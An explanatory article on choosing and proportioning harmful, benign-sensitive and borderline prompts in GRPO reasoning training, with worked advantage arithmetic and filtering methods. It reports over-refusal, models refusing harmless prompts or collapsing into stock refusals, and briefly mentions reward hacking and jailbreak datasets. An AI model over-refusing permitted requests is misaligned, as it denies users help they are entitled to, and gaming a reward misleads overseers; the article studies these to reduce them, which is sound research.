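# Choosing and proportioning harmful and borderline prompts in reasoning reinforcement learning

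## What a mixed batch contains and what can be chosen

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers build much of this skill through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimiser shifts the model towards those that scored well. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the results. The same training run can also include safety prompts, which are requests the model should refuse or requests that only appear to warrant refusal. A developer who mixes safety prompts with mathematics and programming prompts must decide how many of each to include, when to include them, and which to keep.

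Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The model being trained, called the policy, samples several answers, or rollouts, for each prompt, and each rollout receives a numerical reward. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on training its reasoning model of that name, the source of the reward depends on the type of prompt. For a mathematics problem, the policy must put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a simple program compares it with the known solution. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the code against test cases. Open-ended requests can't be checked this way, so DeepSeek trained two reward models, which are neural networks that output a score. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers and the safety model on 106,000 prompts whose answers were labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Other developers use a second language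 model as a judge to grade each answer against written criteria.

DeepSeek turns these rewards into an update by Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The method compares each rollout only with the other rollouts for the same prompt. If a prompt has $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

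If two of eight rollouts on a mathematics problem reach the right number and earn 1, while the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right rollout gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. The optimiser then makes the two right rollouts more probable and the six wrong ones less so. GRPO limits these changes in two ways. It caps the gain in the objective from moving any rollout's probability far from its old value in one update, and it penalises the policy for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts per step.

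Doubling every reward in a group doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which leaves the advantages unchanged, so a developer cannot give safety more weight by using larger rewards for it. The squared advantages in a group also always add up to the number of rollouts (here $2 \times 3 + 6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 8$), unless all the rollouts got the same reward, in which case every advantage is zero. Each prompt on which the rewards differ therefore has roughly the same influence on training. Unless the developer reweights the loss itself, giving safety more influence requires more safety prompts on which the rewards differ.

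### Three kinds of safety prompt

A harmful prompt is a request that the model should not fulfil under the developer's safety policy. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) gives a mild example: "How can I learn to steal people's wallets?" Such a request may be worded plainly or as a jailbreak, which is a rewording meant to get past the model's refusals.

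A benign-sensitive prompt looks harmful but is harmless. One example is "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?", which *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) takes from an earlier test set, XSTest. Declining to answer it is over-refusal, which *OR-Bench* defines as refusing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible.

A borderline prompt is one whose right answer depends on context or consists of partial help. For example, a shopkeeper might ask which shoplifting methods to look out for. Cui and colleagues expect a model to answer, and few people would disagree, but the same facts could help a thief, so a sensible answer would focus more on warning signs than on technique. Terminology varies between papers. Cui and colleagues note that the Llama developers use "borderline" for all prompts that tend to trigger over-refusal, while Kim and colleagues call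 their benign-sensitive prompts "ambiguous".

Developers seldom write these prompts from scratch. A common source of harmful ones is WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset of 262,000 prompts with responses, introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). It contains 50,050 plain harmful requests, 50,050 plain benign requests that resemble them, 82,728 harmful jailbreaks, and 78,706 prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. GPT-4 wrote the plain requests, and language models then reworked them into jailbreak form.

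For *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) instead collected prompts from existing datasets and had people label them. Their 34,248 samples cover 12 core hazard categories and 9 finer ones. They built the set to train classifiers that screen conversations, and it also contains safe material, so anyone who wants harmful prompts from it has to select by label. Annotators could also choose "Needs Caution" for ambiguous cases, which is close to what "borderline" means above. They agreed with one another about 74% of the time, which reflects how unclear the line between the kinds can be.

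OR-Bench supplies 80,000 benign-sensitive prompts. Cui and colleagues had a language model generate 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and rewrite each one as five similar but harmless requests. Three other models then voted on whether the results were safe. FalseReject (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is smaller, with 16,000 prompts across 44 categories, and harder. One model tried to write harmless requests that looked increasingly dangerous, while another tried to recognize them as harmless. The dataset includes only prompts that at least one model in a test pool refused. On a fixed set of models, Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured an average refusal rate of 40.46% for FalseReject and 6.20% for OR-Bench, so those models had little left to learn from most of OR-Bench.

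Several of these datasets include model answers, which supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers, so training uses only the prompts and the label giving each prompt's type.

### Why the reward depends on the kind of prompt

The label matters because it determines whether a refusal passes or fails. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the rule that the AI company Reflection used for its Beam model. If the request is harmless, an answer passes, while a refusal or a pivot (steering the user to something else) fails. If the request is harmful, a refusal or a pivot passes and an answer fails.

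Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for the Harry Potter question, six that answer and two that refuse. If the prompt is labeled "harmless", each answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each refusal about −1.73, so the update makes refusals less likely. If the prompt is mislabeled "harmful", the same rollouts get about −0.58 for each answer and +1.73 for each refusal, and the update trains the policy to over-refuse.

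Developers attach the right reward in different ways:

- DeepSeek sorts each general query into a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset, and the dataset determines which reward model scores it.
- Kim and colleagues use a moderation classifier on harmful prompts and a preference model, which scores how well an answer serves the request, on everything else.
- *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a single judge with changing criteria. It scores answers to safety prompts for safety and helpfulness, and answers to general prompts for task performance alone.

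DeepSeek's safety model scores only whether a response is safe, so it would presumably give a high score to a needless refusal of a harmless prompt in the safety dataset.

Some labels are wrong. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of their generated prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed it would be harmful. That hardly matters in a benchmark, but on about 18 of every thousand prompts, training would reward the policy for complying when it should refuse.

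Borderline prompts don't fit a two-way label well, whatever the error rate. Beam's training set includes what Reflection calls gray-area tasks, but the published scoring rule covers only harmless and harmful prompts, so a gray-area prompt presumably has to be scored as one or the other. For evaluation, Zhang, Xu and colleagues add a third outcome, "safe partial compliance", for a response that avoids the harmful content but still engages with the request. They count it as a success on both harmful and benign prompts. If training rewarded responses the same way, it would allow the shopkeeper's answer, but it would also give full reward to a policy that hedged on everything, including Harry Potter.

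### Why developers mix at all

A developer could train for mathematics first and for safety afterwards, but safety training on its own may weaken reasoning. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* with supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 safe responses to harmful questions in jailbreak form, plus 100 benign prompts. When the safe responses were stock refusals with empty reasoning sections, the average score on three mathematics and programming benchmarks fell from 80.0 to 66.8 for Qwen3-14B and from 73.5 to 54.4 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

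That result did not hold for every model or every kind of safety response. The same stock refusals left a 7-billion-parameter model's score unchanged at 58.4, and safety responses that contained some reasoning mostly lowered scores by a few points or not at all. The damage in the two larger models seems to come more from practice at skipping the reasoning than from safety as a subject. These results don't show whether reinforcement learning does the same damage, but a policy can learn to give stock refusals without being shown them. Kim and colleagues found that training on harmful prompts alone made answers collapse into short default refusals.

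The other worry is blanket refusal, which *WildTeaming at Scale* tested in a controlled comparison, again with supervised training. It fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instruction data combined with different parts of WildJailbreak. The model refused 1.6% of benign prompts that looked like jailbreaks when the mix included all four parts, and 54.4% when it included only the harmful parts. On ordinary-looking benign prompts from XSTest, the refusal rates were close, at 8.8% and 10.0% respectively. The over-refusal was concentrated on the prompts that most resembled the new harmful ones, and the general instruction data did not prevent it. If this carries over to reinforcement learning, even a large share of mathematics prompts cannot replace benign-sensitive ones.

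### The four choices

The safety share is the fraction of all training prompts that come from the safety set. The harmful fraction, which Kim and colleagues write as λ, is the fraction of prompts that are harmful in a set of harmful and harmless ones. Papers may report one without the other, and the two are easy to confuse. In a batch of 1,000 prompts with 900 mathematics and code tasks, 70 harmful prompts and 30 benign-sensitive ones, the safety share is 10% and the harmful fraction of the safety set is 70%. The table shows this batch and two altered versions of it.

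| Mathematics and code | Harmful | Benign-sensitive | Safety share | Harmful fraction | Harmful prompts in whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 70 | 30 | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| 900 | 30 | 70 | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| 800 | 140 | 60 | 20% | 70% | 14% |

Swapping harmful prompts for benign-sensitive ones changes the harmful fraction of the safety set but not the safety share. Doubling the whole safety set raises the safety share without changing the harmful fraction, so readers can't tell from a figure such as "70% harmful" how much of the training went to safety.

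The fraction also depends on what counts as harmless. TARS, the recipe from Kim and colleagues, has no separate block of mathematics in its reinforcement learning, and its harmless prompts include everyday instructions as well as the benign-sensitive ones, so its λ of 0.7 is not quite equivalent to the 70% in the table. A developer also has to count borderline prompts as harmful or harmless, or report them separately.

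Published values of these two numbers rest on different kinds of evidence. Kim and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, training at five values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 with the total held at 2,000 prompts. Reflection gave safety a fixed weight of 5% in the run that trained Beam for alignment. This is one developer's setting, and it doesn't show what 2% or 15% would have done.

The third choice is when to introduce safety prompts, which can be mixed with the mathematics from the first step or added late in training. The second reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used general instruction data and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. DeepSeek's reason was that longer training against a reward model may lead to reward hacking, where the policy finds answers that score well without being good. This example also covers only a single setting.

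The fourth choice is to select prompts according to the policy's own behaviour. A prompt whose rollouts all earn the same reward has zero advantage, so a harmful prompt that the policy always refuses uses computing time without contributing to learning. Reflection dropped the safety tasks that its model already handled reliably before reinforcement learning began. This selection interacts with the other choices because removing easy prompts can change the safety share of a batch that starts at 10%.

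A developer can also train for reasoning and safety in separate runs, then combine the results by on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model generates its own rollouts and learns to match its next-token probabilities more closely to those of one or more teacher models. Reflection built Beam this way from two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for alignment and safety. Beam's 5% figure therefore describes only the data mixture for the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning.

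## Why prompts that are always refused or always answered give no gradient

Suppose the policy refuses a harmful request in all eight of its rollouts, and each refusal earns a reward of 1. The group's mean reward is also 1, so each reward minus the mean is zero. The differences are also zero if the policy answers the request all eight times and earns 0 each time. GRPO divides each difference by the group's standard deviation to get the rollout's advantage. The standard deviation is zero in both cases, so training software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage is zero. GRPO then multiplies each rollout's gradient (the change to the model's weights that would make that rollout more likely) by its advantage, so the rewards from these groups don't change the policy.

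In the safety experiments of *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the researchers first ran GRPO on only 30 prompts and saw no learning. Each prompt came up about 80 times. They attribute the failure to prompts that stopped contributing once the policy's eight responses were all refusals or all equally helpful answers. They did not report how many groups had zero advantages, so this explanation is not backed by a measurement. They then enlarged the set to 1,000 prompts.

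### How often a group is unanimous

Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout succeeds, which means refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one. All $G$ rollouts succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The chance of a useful group, one with at least one success and one failure, is 1 minus this.

| Success rate $p$ | Useful group, $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
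|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 81% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 2% | 6% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt with a 1% success rate is as likely to produce a useful group as one with a 99% success rate. Larger groups are useful more often, but they require more rollouts. At $p = 0.99$, getting one useful group takes about 13 groups of eight or 7 groups of sixteen, a little over 100 rollouts in both cases.

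The share of unanimous groups in a dataset depends on how the success rates are spread. Bay and Yearick (2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*) applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. The share can also grow as the policy improves. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026, *EP-GRPO*) found zero-variance groups in 53.6% of steps early in a GRPO run on mathematics with groups of eight, and in 61.8% late in the run.

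Safety training can have the same problem when every response in a group fails. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with pass-or-fail rewards. Half of their groups of eight contained only unsafe responses. The total share of unanimous groups was therefore at least half, since other groups may have been entirely safe.

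### Dynamic sampling

The standard filter for unanimous groups comes from *DAPO* (2025), a report on training a 32-billion-parameter model for competition mathematics. As training progressed, every rollout was correct for a growing number of problems, so fewer prompts contributed to each update and the updates became noisier. *DAPO* addresses this with dynamic sampling, which generates 16 rollouts for each prompt, discards prompts whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full.

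Adding the filter raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. The researchers added the filter last, after a series of other changes, so the size of the gain may depend on those changes.

The filter can only detect a unanimous group after the policy has generated its rollouts. The ByteDance team argued that this need not slow training much, because the longest answers largely determine how long generation takes. But Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, found that generating rollouts took 192 seconds per step with DAPO, compared with 104 with plain GRPO.

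Zhao and colleagues instead trained a small language model alongside the policy to predict the success rate from the prompt, and skipped prompts whose predicted rate fell outside 0.2 to 0.8. This cut the time to 103 seconds. The same range would be a poor choice for safety, because it would skip a harmful request that the policy answers one time in ten.

All of these results come from mathematics problems. The zero advantage follows from the formula, so it also applies to safety prompts, but the claim that dynamic sampling would improve safety training is an inference. If the responses to a safety prompt all get the same reward more often than the responses to a mathematics problem do, the filter also lowers the share of safety prompts in the batch.

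### Four ways to be unanimous

With pass-or-fail rewards, a safety prompt can produce a unanimous group in four ways.

| Prompt | Policy's behaviour in every rollout | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | 1 | Mastered |
| Harmful | Answers | 0 | Worst failure |
| Harmless | Answers | 1 | Mastered |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0 | Complete over-refusal |

Chen and colleagues point out that a group of entirely safe responses and a group of entirely unsafe ones both have zero advantages. Little is lost when the filter discards a prompt that the model has mastered. But the filter also discards harmful prompts that the model always answers and borderline prompts that it wrongly refuses every time, and these are the behaviours that the developer most wants to change.

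Most models can write a refusal, so a policy that always answers a harmful request is usually capable of refusing but assigns refusals almost no probability on that prompt. A math problem that the policy never solves is different because it may be too hard for now, so it can make sense to set it aside.

The mean raw reward still distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 when every response in a group fails and 1 when every response succeeds. A developer can therefore log the discarded groups by prompt type and mean reward. Without such a log, the average reward on the remaining groups could look good even if the policy answers some harmful requests every time.

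### What the KL penalty still does

A zero advantage removes only the part of the update that comes from rewards. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference copy, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, still applies. Yu and colleagues note that when the rewards are identical, the update depends only on this penalty.

The effect of the penalty for diverging from the reference model depends on how that model behaves. If the reference model already refused a harmful request, the penalty helps keep the refusal in place. If the reference model answered and the policy has since learned to refuse, the penalty pulls the policy back towards answering. Once some rollouts comply, the rewards differ again and push the policy back towards refusing. If both models always answer a harmful request, the penalty preserves that failure.

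Some developers also add an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to spread its probability over more answers. Chen and colleagues worked out what happens when every answer within the policy's reach is unsafe and earns the same reward. The policy that best satisfies the two remaining terms is

$$\pi^*(y \mid q) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H}$$

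where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)$ is the reference model's probability of answer $y$ to prompt $q$, and $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the weights on the penalty and the bonus. With equal weights, $\alpha$ is 0.5. Two harmful answers with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would move to 0.75 and 0.25, so the policy would become more varied without becoming any safer. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern in training. On difficult harmful prompts, the rate of unsafe responses stayed high while their meanings grew more diverse.

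When dynamic sampling discards a prompt, it also removes that prompt's KL penalty, because the prompt's group of responses never enters the update. DAPO has no KL penalty, since its developers expected reasoning training to move the policy far from its starting point. In a DAPO run, the model's behavior on a discarded safety prompt changes only through updates on other prompts.

### Getting a signal from prompts that always fail

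One remedy is a supervised warm-up. Before reinforcement learning, the developer fine-tunes the model on safe responses to harmful prompts and helpful answers to benign but sensitive ones. The warm-up can help without making the policy reliable, since raising the success rate from 0.1% to 10% would raise the chance that a group of eight responses contains both successes and failures from about 1% to 57%. The responses need some care, though, because Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that stock refusals can weaken reasoning.

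The supervised signal can also continue during reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues' method, Beacon, adds a training term that raises the probability of a prewritten safe response to each harmful prompt. This term gives a gradient even when every rollout fails. They scored safety by averaging the harmful-response rates on three benchmarks with the over-refusal rate on a fourth. For Qwen3-4B, this average was 22.58% before training, 24.94% after plain GRPO and 1.69% after Beacon. Beacon also changes the rewards, the KL penalty and the choice of rollouts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the safe responses contributed.

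Larger groups are a simpler remedy, but they work only if the policy succeeds occasionally. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues prove in *Where Groups Split* (2026) that each added rollout lowers the chance that all rollouts succeed or all fail, for any success rate strictly between 0 and 1. Prompts with rare successes still need very large groups. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69 rollouts for its average update to reach 95% of the size that an extremely large group would give, compared with 11 rollouts for a prompt with a 50% success rate.

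A short run of failures doesn't prove that success is impossible. Ellison and colleagues estimate a success rate of 10% after four failures in four attempts. At that rate, a group of eight rollouts would have a 57% chance of containing at least one success, so it may be worth sampling more before deciding that a prompt needs a different remedy.

Finer rewards can separate responses that a pass-or-fail rule scores the same. The judge in *Safety Mid-Training* scores responses on a five-point scale. Suppose all eight responses to a harmful request are unsafe, but three leave out the most dangerous step. If those three get 2 points and the others get 1, the update moves the policy towards leaving that step out.

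The drawback is that an advantage only measures how a response compares with the others. Chen and colleagues warn that an unsafe response can get a positive advantage for being less bad than the rest. On a harmless prompt, a polite refusal with some general information could likewise score higher than a curt one. Repeated updates might eventually lead to real answers or just to more polite refusals.

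The developer can also change the prompt. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) describes methods from mathematics training that supply part of the solution or extra information when a problem is too hard. In safety training, the developer might remove the jailbreak wording from a harmful request that the policy always answers, then restore it once refusals start to appear. If the policy always refuses a harmless question, the developer might state the question's innocent purpose more openly. If the policy always refuses a harmful request, the developer can make the request harder by disguising it with a jailbreak. These safety uses are inferences from mathematics training, and success on an altered prompt may not carry over to the original.

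### What the division does to a rare failure

Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts refuse a harmful request and one complies. The mean reward is $15/16 = 0.9375$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.9375 \times 0.0625} \approx 0.242$. The compliance gets an advantage of $-0.9375/0.242 \approx -3.87$, and each refusal gets $0.0625/0.242 \approx +0.26$. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be about −0.94 and +0.06. The update therefore strongly penalizes the single compliance and slightly reinforces each refusal.

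Dividing by the standard deviation also gives the whole prompt more influence. The squared advantages have the same total in every useful group, but the size of the update still varies. Bay and Yearick show that for pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO's update equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average gradients of the successes and the failures. If that difference is held fixed, the group with one compliance produces an update about half as large as an evenly split group's, since their standard deviations are 0.242 and 0.5. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, multiplies the difference by the squared standard deviation instead, so the one-compliance group's update is less than a quarter as large as the evenly split group's.

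This is useful if the rare compliance is real, but the judge's mistakes are magnified in the same way. Suppose the policy always refuses a request, and the judge wrongly fails 1% of the refusals. About 15% of groups of 16 would then contain at least one wrong grade and look useful. Dynamic sampling would keep these groups and discard the correctly graded ones, and a good refusal could get an advantage of −3.87. A developer should therefore check some of the rare failures by hand, especially on prompts that seem nearly mastered.

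### Scores that are never quite equal

A reward model usually gives a continuous score, so eight good refusals are unlikely to get the same score. Suppose four of them score 0.980 and four score 0.982. The mean is 0.981 and the standard deviation is 0.001, so the advantages are about −1 and +1. A group with four compliances scored 0 and four refusals scored 1 would get the same advantages. The policy refused in all eight rollouts, but a filter that removes groups with identical rewards would keep this one. The update would then reinforce whatever small differences in wording happened to score higher.

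*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in tasks such as revising scientific paragraphs and reviewing contracts. In some groups, no rollout made a meaningful revision, yet the rollouts still got distinguishable advantages, and the model eventually collapsed into making no revisions.

As one remedy, they applied a variance filter once before training. It measured how much the model's certainty about words in a reference answer varied between rollouts, then kept mainly the prompts where it varied most. Adding the filter raised their method's score on contract review from 80.8 to 84.5 and also helped on the other three datasets. None of these datasets concerned safety, and most safety prompts have no single reference answer to measure against.

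A simpler version for safety would discard any group whose reward standard deviation falls below a threshold. A threshold of 0.05 would discard the group of refusals scored 0.980 and 0.982. It would keep a group with 15 refusals scored 0.98 and one compliance scored 0.02, because the standard deviation is about 0.23. If the compliance were replaced by a slightly flawed refusal scored 0.90, the standard deviation would be only 0.02 and the threshold would discard that group too. The threshold should be above the reward model's ordinary noise, which a developer could estimate by scoring many equally good refusals. A high threshold will also remove some real but mild failures.

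### Removing mastered prompts for good

A mastered prompt uses up rollouts each time it is sampled, so a developer may want to remove it permanently. Zhang and Stratos (2026) did this for mathematics training in *ReNCE*, removing a problem once more than 80% of its rollouts shared the top reward in their group. They found this sufficient in their setting, a 4-billion-parameter model trained for 50 rounds of rollouts. Reflection made a similar choice when it pruned Beam's safety tasks.

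The rule from Zhang and Stratos would be risky for safety prompts. With their groups of eight, it removes a prompt if seven or eight rollouts in one group get the top score. A policy that answers a harmful request one time in five would pass this test about half the time ($8 \times 0.8^7 \times 0.2 + 0.8^8 \approx 0.50$). The published rule also counts rollouts that share the top reward even if that reward is low, so taken literally it would treat eight harmful answers that all score 0 as mastery. A safety version would have to count successes instead.

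Chakma and colleagues show that difficulty labels based on small samples can be unreliable. They labeled mathematics problems as hard if the model's success rate was 10% or lower, then compared the sets of hard problems across repeated evaluations. With 8 to 16 rollouts per problem, the overlap between two sets (the number of problems in both divided by the number in either) was only 0.63 to 0.73. They estimated that an overlap of 0.90 would take about 242 rollouts. Of 218 problems excluded because they had earned no reward in training, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts. Labels of "mastered", at the other end of the scale, are subject to the same sampling error, although its size would depend on how many safety prompts lie near the threshold.

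Even a correct label can go out of date as training on other prompts changes the policy. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a condition under which updates from harmful prompts make a model more likely to refuse benign-sensitive ones. If a developer has removed the benign-sensitive prompts the model had mastered but kept the harmful ones, the remaining training may not correct this shift. *WildTeaming at Scale* left out the benign prompts and found over-refusal, which points to the same risk.

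Refusals of harmful prompts could weaken in a similar way during long training on mathematics, though the mathematics results above can't show how often this happens. Ellison and colleagues give no extra weight to a problem whose success rate falls during a short trial run, because the fall may be forgetting rather than a useful return to mixed results. For a harmful prompt, though, forgetting would be a good reason to train on it again.

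Dynamic sampling allows for this because it discards a group only for the current step. If the chance that the policy complies with a harmful request rises from 0.1% to 5%, the chance that a group of 16 rollouts gives a gradient rises from about 2% to 56%. Training on the prompt then starts to correct the policy again without any action from the developer. However, the policy must keep generating rollouts for prompts that usually contribute nothing.

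A developer could waste fewer rollouts by setting mastered prompts aside, testing a sample of them at regular intervals, and returning those that the policy no longer handles reliably. It could also weight the selection of safety prompts by difficulty, so that easy ones still appear but less often. Neither Zhang and Stratos's mathematics runs nor Beam's published choice compares re-testing with permanent removal on safety prompts. However, removing a prompt too early is the worse error, because it can leave the policy answering a harmful request with nothing in training to correct it, while keeping a mastered prompt only wastes some rollouts. This favours re-testing, at least for the harmful prompts.

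## Multi-Task GRPO: keeping the planned proportions after filtering

A planned mixture keeps its proportions after filtering only if every task loses the same fraction of its groups to unanimity. Multi-Task GRPO (MT-GRPO), a training method from February 2026, is based on the finding that these fractions can differ widely. When a model was trained on several kinds of puzzle at once, some kinds produced unanimous groups far more often than others. Sampling tasks equally therefore doesn't give them equal influence, because tasks with more useful groups change the policy more.

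The main Multi-Task GRPO experiment trained the base model Qwen-2.5-3B on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must make a target number from three to five given integers. In Zebra, it solves logic puzzles by matching entities to properties. In ARC, it sees three examples of a hidden rule that transforms a string and must apply the rule to a new string. With 72 rollouts per prompt, groups whose rollouts all received the same reward should have been rarer than with the usual 8 or 16, yet filtering still removed a much larger proportion of ARC groups than Zebra groups.

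In one run, ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but supplied only about 0.45 of the groups that survived filtering. In another, the figures were 0.63 and 0.36. Based on these averages, an ARC prompt was roughly a fifth to a third as likely to produce a surviving group as a prompt from the other two tasks.

### Enforcing the ratio on what survives

MT-GRPO's first fix, the ratio-preserving sampler, applies the weights to the groups left after filtering instead of to the prompts drawn. It builds each batch in four steps:

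1. It draws a target number of useful groups for each task at random, according to the task weights. The targets add up to the batch size.
2. It samples three times as many prompts as the batch needs, generates rollouts for them and discards the unanimous groups.
3. It counts the survivors for each task. If a task is short of its target, the sampler draws more prompts from that task, up to a fixed number of extra rounds (ten in the main experiment).
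4. It keeps each task's survivors up to the target. If a task is still short when the rounds run out, surplus groups from other tasks take the empty places.

This can take many rounds when one task loses most of its groups. The second fix, acceptance-aware sampling, anticipates the loss. The software keeps a running estimate $\rho_k$ of the fraction of groups that task $k$ loses, and multiplies the task's weight $z_k$ by

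$$m_k = \min\left(\frac{1}{1-\rho_k},\ 5\right)$$

before rescaling the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two tasks have equal weights, and one loses 20% of its groups while the other loses 60%. The multipliers are 1.25 and 2.5, so the sampler draws a third of its prompts from the first task and two thirds from the second. About 27% of all the prompts drawn then survive from each task, which is the even split the developer wanted. The cap of 5 stops a nearly hopeless task from swallowing the whole draw.

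MT-GRPO also adjusts the weights during training. It scores each task by its latest improvement plus a multiple of its average reward, then shifts weight towards the tasks with low scores.

The developers tested each part separately. With the sampler alone and equal weights, accuracy was 54.6% on the weakest task and 68.9% on average, compared with 52.6% and 65.2% for DAPO, which filters without preserving ratios. This is the most relevant comparison here, but the gain is modest, since two points on the weakest task is about four puzzles in a test set of 200. Reweighting alone raised plain GRPO's accuracy on the weakest task from 30.3% to 41.9% but cut its average from 52.0% to 43.9%. Using both parts raised accuracy on the weakest task to 58.8%.

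Larger mixtures gave similar results. On nine tasks (three difficulty levels of each puzzle), the full method's accuracy on the weakest task was 6 points higher than DAPO's and 16 points higher than plain GRPO's. On a mixture of mathematics, ARC and science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 37.6% on its weakest task when trained with the method and 25.0% when trained with DAPO. The extra sampling made each step of the main experiment about 10% slower than DAPO's, but the method still reached 50% on the weakest task in 38.6 hours instead of 98.

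The developers tested no safety task. What follows applies their arithmetic to safety as an illustration, with invented rates.

### How a 10% safety share becomes 2%

The effective share of safety is the fraction of useful groups that come from safety prompts. If $s$ is the sampled safety share, and $u_s$ and $u_r$ are the chances that a safety prompt and a reasoning prompt give a useful group, then

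$$\text{effective share} = \frac{s\,u_s}{s\,u_s + (1-s)\,u_r}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, 100 harmful and 900 reasoning tasks, with 16 rollouts each. If 70% of the reasoning groups are useful, that makes 630 useful groups. If the policy refuses every harmful prompt at the same rate, the unanimity formula gives the number of useful groups among the harmful prompts.

| Refusal rate | Useful harmful groups out of 100 | Effective safety share | Harmful prompts needed for 10% |
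|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81 | 11% | 86 |
| 97% | 39 | 5.8% | 180 |
| 99% | 15 | 2.3% | 470 |
| 99.9% | 1.6 | 0.25% | 4,400 |

At a refusal rate of 90%, safety has slightly more than its planned share after filtering, because harmful prompts produce useful groups more often than reasoning prompts do. At 99%, its share is a fifth of what it was at 90%, even though the developer has not changed the mixture. A fixed sampling weight, such as the one Reflection used for Beam, sets only the proportions of prompts drawn before filtering.

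In the last column, the developer keeps the 900 reasoning prompts. They then need 70 useful safety groups to make up a tenth of 700, and at 99% refusal that takes $70 / 0.1485 \approx 470$ harmful prompts. The extra 370 prompts add about 5,900 rollouts to the original 16,000, an increase of 37%. Compute probably rises by less than that, since a refusal is usually much shorter than a worked solution. At 99.9% refusal, the developer would need more than five times the original number of rollouts.

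MT-GRPO's own settings would barely fill the harmful share of a batch at a 99.9% refusal rate. Suppose a batch needs 1,000 useful groups, 100 of them harmful. At 99% refusal the cap already applies, but the first draw of 3,000 prompts would still include 840 harmful ones, which would yield about 125 useful groups. At 99.9% those 840 would yield about 13, and the two extra rounds allowed in the nine-task experiment would bring the total to about 109, after 9,000 prompts. Above that refusal rate, surplus reasoning groups would start to fill the places meant for harmful ones.

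The result does not depend heavily on the assumed 70%. Yu and colleagues found zero-variance groups in 58.77% of steps over a whole GRPO run on mathematics with groups of eight, which suggests a useful rate nearer 41%. At that rate, and with groups of eight for the harmful prompts too, the effective share of harmful prompts at 99% refusal is 2.0%.

The assumption that every harmful prompt has the same refusal rate is more fragile. Suppose instead that the policy always refuses 98 of the 100 prompts and refuses the other two half the time. The average is still 99%, but only two groups are useful and the effective share is about 0.3%. A developer therefore can't calculate the effective share from the average refusal rate alone. Counting the useful groups directly is easy, because the filter has to identify them anyway.

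### The harmful fraction shifts too

Filtering can also change the balance within the safety set. Suppose the 100 safety prompts include 70 harmful ones that the policy refuses 99% of the time and 30 benign-sensitive ones that it answers 90% of the time. The harmful prompts give about 10 useful groups and the benign-sensitive prompts about 24. The harmful fraction therefore falls from the planned 70% to about 30%, and most of the safety signal teaches the policy to answer.

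Supervised training does not have this problem because every example has a target response to learn from. *CHASE* (2026), which trains models to resist adversarial rewrites of harmful requests, uses equal numbers of harmful and benign examples in its supervised stage so that helpfulness balances refusal. Using equal numbers of prompts does not guarantee that balance under GRPO.

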